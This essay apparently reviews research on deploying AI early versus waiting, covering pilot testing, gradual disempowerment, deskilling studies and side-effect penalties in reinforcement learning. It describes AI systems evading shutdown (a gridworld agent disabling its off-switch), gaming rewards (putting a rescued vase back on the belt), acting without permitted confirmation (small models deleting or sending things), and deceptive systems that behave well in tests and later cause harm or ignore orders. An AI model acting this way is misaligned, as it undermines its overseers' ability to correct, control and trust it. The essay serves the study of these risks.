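In their model, a test on n users produces useful information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is between 0 and 1. If the test group is one-hundredth of κ, that probability is 10% when α is 0.5 but 63% when α is 0.1. The best test size also depends on how much an informed decision would be worth later and how much harm each extra user is expected to add now.

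Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026. In their model of release decisions, however, developers bear only part of the harm and expect less of it than the public does, so they test on too many people and release too readily.

Taxes do not fully solve this problem. A tax charged after harm occurs does little to deter a developer who expects none. The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance and adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. This is a reason not to rely on the corrective tax in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, at least when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Regulatory sandboxes provide an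 institutional precedent for such limits. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed.

The two-stage policy relies on the regulator being able to withdraw an algorithm after testing it. Guerreiro and colleagues model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Testing then has no value, so the regulator should allow algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This is a severe way to model irreversibility because it removes the later decision about whether to expand use, as well as the chance to withdraw. In the fishery example, a permanent pilot was still worthwhile because the owner could spare the other nine-tenths. The severe model fits systems whose harm spreads beyond the test group.

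Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar recommendation from a company's point of view. Tewari works for an AI-focused investment firm. In the paper's model, a company can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait while the technology improves. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. The model defines irreversibility as money the company cannot recover and software that becomes obsolete, and does not include harm to other people.

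In one of Tewari's illustrations, a system installed now would capture only 20% of later improvements in AI. A pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system could capture 80% of the improvements, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a pilot should produce knowledge that applies to later models, since knowledge that applies only to the current one may be worthless when the next arrives. Fishery managers who learn to recognise dangerous quotas can use that knowledge with any later program, whereas a good record for this year's program may be weak evidence about its replacement. Tewari also advises companies to decide in advance which results would lead them to expand or abandon a pilot.

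### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against holding AI back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep AI under control with largely familiar methods. Organisations give a new system power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor see this caution as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, so they expect badly specified objectives to cause trouble early, while the stakes are low.

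One exception is Kyoto University, where the first sign of trouble was the loss of real research data. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that such mistakes teach other organisations to be more careful.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports waiting at least as well as it supports deployment, since astronomers learned the answer without anyone having to risk an impact.

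Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is cybersecurity. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested and patched their products more effectively, and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The companies' measures helped regardless of the source of an attack. The update is mostly about misuse, but the 2025 essay argues that the same defences would also limit the damage from misaligned systems.

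Supporters of early deployment reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It depends on a single barrier, which they think would not hold for long because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions also fall on companies that have not caused the harm themselves, and may keep useful tools from people who would use them for defense. A country that waits while others don't may gain little safety from the delay.

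Kapoor and Narayanan admit that during the change to new security tools, teenagers could for a time bring down leading shopping websites and search engines. They expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at serious risk, and they say governments have invested too little in protecting them. This weakens the case for deploying widely now, because only existing defences can contain the next failure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons, including the danger of falling behind adversaries.

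Defences that help a country absorb harm also give it less reason to speed up adoption just to find out about that harm. In Gans's model, if people learn from use and can reverse adoption, anything that lowers the damage also lowers the value of discovering it early.

### What delay costs

By waiting, the fishery's owner gave up 10 in the first period. A whole economy could give up far more. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when the economic gains from AI would justify a risk of human extinction. In a simple version of the model, described in notes on a talk (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption but adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by people's utility from consumption.

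The website The Digital Speaker summarises Jones's best-known example, in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. After 40 years, incomes would be about 50 times as high, and people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for that gain.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. Suppose that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The planner then chooses the number of years T that maximises

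e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is utility. The best T is 40 years, which gives a 67% chance of survival. But this answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Logarithmic utility means that relative risk aversion is 1. If it is 2 and everything else stays the same, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

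The example shows how large the benefits of deployment could be, but not that a pause would forfeit them. If growth starts a year later, people reach each level of income about a year later. Those who die in the meantime lose the benefits for good, and this loss would be especially serious if AI could have saved their lives. The simple model also leaves out the main reason for pausing, which is to learn about the risk. The results can also depend on how researchers calculate them. An extension of Jones's work, also called *The AI Dilemma*, carried a correction in August 2025 because its code had missed the best solutions. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases.

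### Surviving the first failure

The main reply to the case for early deployment is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and still have something to protect. In Gans's model, the planner can always subtract the damage and carry on to the second period, but a society that had lost its only source of food could not. The *Economic Policy* summary of his work accepts that learning from use is much less helpful when nobody can reverse adoption, and recommends looking for more reliable laboratory tests in that case.

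For smaller losses, the case for learning from use depends on whether anyone is left who can apply the lesson. A fishery that loses its stock cannot use what it has learned, but other fisheries can if they are not already running the same program. If they all adopt it in the same season, they may all discover the fault at the same time. Staggered adoption preserves some of the benefits of early use and leaves some fisheries able to act on the results. For a power grid, learning from use depends on whether operators could restore the grid after the kind of outage that would reveal the flaw.

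Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the first failures will be small. This is plausible for a system that takes instructions too literally, since it will probably do so in minor tasks as well as major ones. It is less convincing for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address with better detection, partly by using AI. If detection fails, though, a long record of good behaviour in minor tasks would be weak evidence of how the system would behave in important ones.

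People learn little even from a survivable failure if they can't tell what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm after years of mass use. Sometimes the lesson is clear but comes late. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recalls that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Governments banned them only after leaded petrol had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer. Gans concludes that people should run more small experiments with AI while they can still limit the damage, and should change institutions and infrastructure so that adoption is easier to reverse.

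## The case that the danger lies in gradual dependence

Gans advises keeping adoption reversible, but a third group of writers doubts that people can. In their view, people can lose the ability to go back even while every system works as intended, so the harm can be irreversible without any single failure being permanent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, η, the chance that a sector cannot switch back after a disaster, stays the same however long the sector has used the new technology. Suppose instead that each year of use cuts the chance of being able to switch back by a tenth, as experienced staff retire and managers scrap old equipment. Then η is 10% after one year and 65% after ten. Meanwhile μ, the probability that a disaster lies ahead, falls from 20% to about 13% over ten years without one. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a disaster is coming and that the sector could not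 escape it if it came now. That chance rises from about 2% after one year to about 9% after ten, and is still about 3% after 40. The one-tenth figure is invented, but any steady rise in η has a similar effect, so the danger of being trapped can grow even as years pass without a disaster.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed version of this view. It applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as software. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

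Institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause may matter more: institutions cannot run without human labour and cooperation. Firms need workers, and workers' wages make them customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

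Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. If AI can do almost all cognitive work better and more cheaply, there may be no such work to move to. Firms and ministries then have less reason to employ people, and those that still do fall behind those that don't. As these institutions need workers less, workers can put less pressure on them. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less need for educated and contented citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or a similar source and can therefore give less attention to its population.

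Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a healthy institution will correct a failing one, for example by having the state regulate the market. First, companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which brings them more profit. Second, a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

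In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", since people would need that influence to win it back.

All of this could happen even if every program did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems would not be enough.

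### Related accounts of slow failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers an explanation of how people could become dangerously dependent on automated systems without noticing. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure over short periods, and the measures are only stand-ins for what people care about. For instance, a police force can use software to reduce complaints about crime, and the software may eventually do it by suppressing the complaints. People can correct such measures for a while, but as the systems grow more complex, the task becomes too hard for unaided people, and they hand it to software that pursues measurable goals of its own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because the usual signs of trouble are among the measures the software has learned to improve.

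The second half of Christiano's essay does depend on misaligned systems, specifically deceptive ones that behave well while they gain influence. The danger point is when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano expects such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or some other shock. The essay also gives a reason to doubt the view, shared by Narayanan and Kapoor, that small failures will teach people in time. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may lack the will to take expensive precautions.

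Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the large-scale risks of AI by who is responsible. Their first category is harm that nobody in particular is responsible for. In their illustrative story, competing firms sell software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Automated companies negotiate faster than others and prefer to deal with each other. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, freight, utilities and manufacturing can supply all of one another's needs, and the group needs no human workers or customers. Critch and Russell call this group a "production web". People already rely on it for food and shelter by the time they are sure it is harming them.

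The story describes how an economy could physically keep going without people, which Kulveit and colleagues need for their argument. It also illustrates a severe case of practical irreversibility. People in the story can still shut the companies down, but even in the best case, doing so would bring decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, when manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment have each made the others harder to deal with.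 Much of the harm in this example comes from misuse. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh expects the process to end in collapse.

Kasirzadeh describes a zigzag path to collapse, in which society partly recovers from each disruption but declines overall. If that is right, successful recoveries are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because each may have taken longer, or restored less, than the one before. The weakness of this account is that Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to judge how close any real society is to one.

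### How the way back closes

After ten years of using software to set catch quotas, a fisheries ministry may have sold its survey boats and closed the office where its biologists estimated fish stocks, because each year it looked wasteful to pay for two ways of doing the same job. The ministry would then depend on the software, although nobody had decided to make it permanent. If the software had to be replaced, fish stocks could collapse before the ministry was able to rebuild the office and the fleet.

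The ministry may also lose its experts before the program is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for work they expect machines to take over. The resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary.

Competition can prevent even those who have kept their experts from reversing their dependence on AI. In Critch and Russell's story, companies that insist on human workers cannot match their rivals' prices. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that this competition could start well before machines replace anyone, because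 people working with assistants may outcompete people working alone. If they also let the assistants' values shape the results, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

The new system also creates groups that benefit from keeping it. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. Tobacco companies did the same for many years. A supplier of quota software would have a motive to fund studies concluding that fisheries cannot manage without it.

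### What pilots and doctors lose

Researchers have measured loss of skill better than any other part of this argument, and airline pilots have worked with automation longer than people in most professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, though few of them practised without aids.

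The pilots did much worse at the thinking that the computers normally did for them. When they had to navigate by radio beacon, which they had all learned but no longer practised, only one completed the flight without a significant error. In another test, the researchers made an altimeter give false readings. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit also had a working altimeter. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which suggests that skill depends on whether people keep track of what the automation is doing. The study had no comparison group and did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much of the weakness came from automation.

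*Flying the Needles* (2016) does find some loss of manual control. In this study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, flew less precisely than short-haul crews. This is compatible with the results of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. In *Flying the Needles*, the larger of the two studies, recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep manual control as a fallback, because airlines can schedule practice.

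The evidence from medicine is newer and more disputed. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. HMP Global Learning Network reported that doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study: it followed only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

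A Norwegian trial tested whether such an effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
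|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Polish researchers had measured unassisted work during a period when the doctors were also using AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using it. Their results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the one measured in Poland, but they don't rule out a smaller one, and the experienced doctors used the AI for months rather than years.

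Even brief use can have a short-term effect. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the next three problems and were less persistent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews such experiments and cautions that none establishes a durable loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the medical studies.

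Together, the studies support the claim that people who stop practising a skill can get worse at it, especially at diagnosing faults and keeping track of a situation, the abilities they would need most if the automation failed. They do not support the claim that the loss is permanent. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls this loss the easiest of the training problems to remedy in principle, because teachers can see it in assessments and restore the practice that AI displaced.

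But restoring the practice requires someone who remembers how to do the work. The 747 pilots had all learned to navigate by beacon, and every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. These studies therefore provide little evidence about a generation that never learns the skill, as would happen under anticipatory disinvestment.

### Whether dependence can be undone

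Most dependence is harmless. People depend on electricity and on surgeons, for example, without losing control of their lives. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require two things for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation that people can revoke does not meet that condition, however much they delegate.

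Proponents would accept the condition but ask what "can revoke" means. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Until that day, the leaders had formally been able to revoke their delegation. Even in less extreme cases, few organisations know what they would lose by withdrawing a system, because few have tried.

Another objection is that governments have banned profitable technologies that industry relied on, such as leaded petrol and Freon. Kulveit and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that technology has usually turned out well because thriving economies and states still needed people. Replacing a technology is also different from doing without it, and drivers who gave up leaded petrol could keep their cars. Similarly, a ministry could probably exchange one quota program for another fairly easily, so dependence on a particular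 supplier is a weak reason for alarm. Going back to human judgement would be much harder, and the ministry would need to do so only if all the available programs shared a flaw or nobody could tell which to trust.

The claim that people have influence because institutions need their labour is a weaker point in the argument. Retired people supply little labour, yet politicians court them eagerly. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a rentier economy does less damage where strong institutions came first. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that no state has yet been able to do without most of its working population, so governments in these examples still depend on workers. If so, the central step of the argument has no direct precedent, and the oil states are only a partial one.

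The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress came in bursts with long pauses, institutions would have more time to adjust.

Aviation is the best evidence that a profession can automate heavily and still keep its manual skills. It learned part of this lesson from a disaster in 2009, when the automatic flight system of an Air France airliner handed control to the crew over the Atlantic and the aircraft stalled and crashed. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. Guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates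 American aviation, has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual skills. When a regulator requires every airline to pay for practice, no airline gains an advantage by dropping it. Proponents of the gradual-dependence argument can fairly reply that competing states have no comparable authority over them.

If prosperity may conceal decline, proponents of the theory could count any outcome as support, so the theory needs tests that it could fail. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence results. Labour's share of output has been stable for over a century, so a steep and lasting fall would support their premise about automation. Showing that people had lost influence would also require evidence that governments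 in heavily automated economies had become less responsive to voters than governments in similar but less automated ones. If labour's share collapsed and voters still won policies that cost AI companies a great deal of money, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

A more direct test is to practise withdrawal. Each year the ministry could run one fishery without its program and record how long the change took, what it cost and how good the quotas were. If the cost rose every year despite this practice, that would support the view that use alone gradually makes a program impossible to withdraw. If the cost stayed level for a decade while reliance on the program grew elsewhere, that would be evidence against it. These drills would still underestimate the difficulty of a general withdrawal. During a drill the ministry could borrow experts from its neighbours, but it could not do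 so if a shared flaw forced every ministry to withdraw its program in the same season.

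## Why an optimising system can destroy options its designers wanted to keep

A program can also cause a permanent loss even if no one has come to depend on it. The dispute over whether to wait or deploy early is partly about whether such losses require an unusual failure, like the bug in the Kyoto script, or result from ordinary optimisation.

### What the objective leaves out

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way, and going around it takes longer. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could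 also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting.

An objective that covers only one part of the world gives no weight to the rest, so a system optimising for it can cause a large disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. For example, a fishery program that maximises the catch would choose a plan that lands 100,001 tonnes and ruins the spawning grounds over one that lands 100,000 tonnes and leaves them intact. A cruder program that accepted the first decent plan might spare the grounds by luck.

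Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds on a similar idea. Its baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Its orthogonal value is what people would get from a course of events that is very simple to describe and unrelated to their preferences, such as a random arrangement of the environment. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 10, an agent that leaves people with 99 has done minor harm, such as breaking a vase, and one that leaves them with 20 has undone most of what human activity had achieved. The paper does not measure against the worst possible outcome, because reaching that would take a malicious agent, and the paper is about catastrophes that arise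 as by-products.

The argument applies most directly to systems that maximise a written formula. A language model has learned a good deal from human text about what people mind losing, so it may avoid breaking a vase even if its instructions don't mention it. But the model does not reliably act on that knowledge. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, gave small language models the tools of an office assistant and told them to confirm with the user before any irreversible action. Before further training, one model still deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in a single set of tests.

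Some side effects also prevent their own correction. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe design as a game of many rounds, in which designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. This works as long as the agent can still do well under the corrected version. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, a better reward function does not undo the damage. Designers who deploy a system to learn how to improve it rely on the same condition, which an incomplete objective does not protect.

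### Exploration without a way back

An agent that is still learning has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), most exploration algorithms have strong guarantees only if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can head for whatever it has tried least. Most physical systems do not meet this condition, because some mistakes, such as crashing a robot helicopter, leave the agent unable to return to its earlier state.

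Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. A policy, or way of acting, is δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it could get back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent needs to know which route leads back, not just that one exists. If one road leads home, another is a dead end, and the agent does not know which is which, setting out is unsafe because it might take the dead end. Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check, although it also rules out some safe exploration.

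In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) simulated a rover exploring a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. Under a version of their exploration method that ignored the need to return soon, the rover reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Under the full method, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

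A program that sets fishing quotas is also exploring when it raises the catch to see how the stock responds. When only a few things can go wrong, designers can protect against each of them, for instance by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this would work for an agent running a power grid, because such an agent could fail in too many ways. They also ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Supporters of waiting would say that a safer way to learn, like the book, is usually available.

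### Measuring lost options

Forbidding every irreversible action would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time t, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The penalty has weight β and depends on d, which measures how far sₜ₊₁ deviates from the baseline state s′ₜ₊₁. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for the time saved by the shortcut, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

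Their measures of deviation start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under π, E is the average over chance events, and max_π selects the best policy. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make slow routes count for less. If γ is 1, R is the best available chance of ever reaching y.

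The simplest penalty is unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It doesn't depend on the size of the damage. If an agent breaks one of a hundred vases, the baseline state becomes permanently unreachable and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has destroyed:

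d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ_{s∈S} max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state s, the formula calculates how reachable s is from the baseline state minus how reachable it is from the current state. It counts any gain in reachability as zero, then averages the losses over all states.

Suppose a fish stock has only four possible states and γ is 1. Under the baseline, managers could bring about any of them. After a season of heavy fishing, the stock can no longer grow back.

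| State of the stock | Reachability under the baseline | Reachability after heavy fishing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the boats had caught the last fish, only one state would remain reachable and the penalty would be 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases if the baseline stock was abundant.

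A γ below 1 also captures practical irreversibility. With yearly steps and a γ of 0.9, an abundant stock that would take 20 years to restore has a reachability of only about 0.12, even though managers could eventually restore it.

Turner and colleagues measure options by how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the penalty

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

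where the sum runs over a set of auxiliary goals, numbered i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could expect to earn towards goal i after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

where r is the task reward, λ is the penalty's weight, and Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are four such goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still bring about one of the four states of the stock and 0 if it cannot. Heavy fishing then has a penalty of 2 and a scale of 4, which gives 0.5 again.

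The two measures differ when an action increases the agent's abilities. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch leaves it better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalise this.

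Designers do not need to know the right auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough in one test. They argue that this works because damaging a useful machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

### Choosing a baseline

A poor baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

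The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes by itself, so the agent loses reward for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would have been irreversible. A quota program with this baseline might try to suppress natural swings in the fish stock.

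Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. That removes the reason to interfere, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In the second gridworld, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, a program that had saved a fishery could reduce its penalty by letting the fishery collapse afterwards.

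The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. The method also has to simulate what would follow in order to detect delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt.

The third gridworld tests sensitivity to magnitude. The agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route traps the box in a corner. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99.

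| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Removed the sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Put the vase back | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Agents with the unreachability penalty trapped the box whichever baseline they used. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. A penalty was therefore much needed only in the box world, and a badly designed one did serious harm in the other two.

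Stepwise inaction is also a weak baseline when doing nothing would cause harm. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty ignores any damage that the crash would have caused anyway. A controller that must act constantly to balance a power grid could have the same problem, because much of the damage it did might seem small compared with the blackout that would follow if it stopped.

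### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. It passed all five tests when it used the stepwise inaction baseline and had a perfect model of the world. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two, because the agent disabled its off-switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. They expect that relative reachability would also pass with their design choices. Attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test when the agent had no model for looking ahead.

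These worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but green patterns are worth nothing. SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells with those on a board that develops without the agent.

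Agents with no penalty learned their tasks but did a lot of damage. A simple penalty for every change from the starting state forced a trade-off between limiting damage and completing the task. When the task was to create patterns on an otherwise static board, the heaviest penalty cut damage to green cells from 35% of the possible maximum to 13%, but performance fell from 48% to 27%. The penalty failed badly on boards with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random. In one task, even a mild penalty raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 9% to 91% because, in a larger-scale version of the sushi problem, it rewarded agents for keeping the board as it had been at the start.

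Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Their single auxiliary goal came from a neural network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
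| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The results near spawners are the most impressive, since a simpler penalty left the agent wandering and usually earning no reward. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used to train them, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. When the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving. The method reduces damage only once the agent has learned, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

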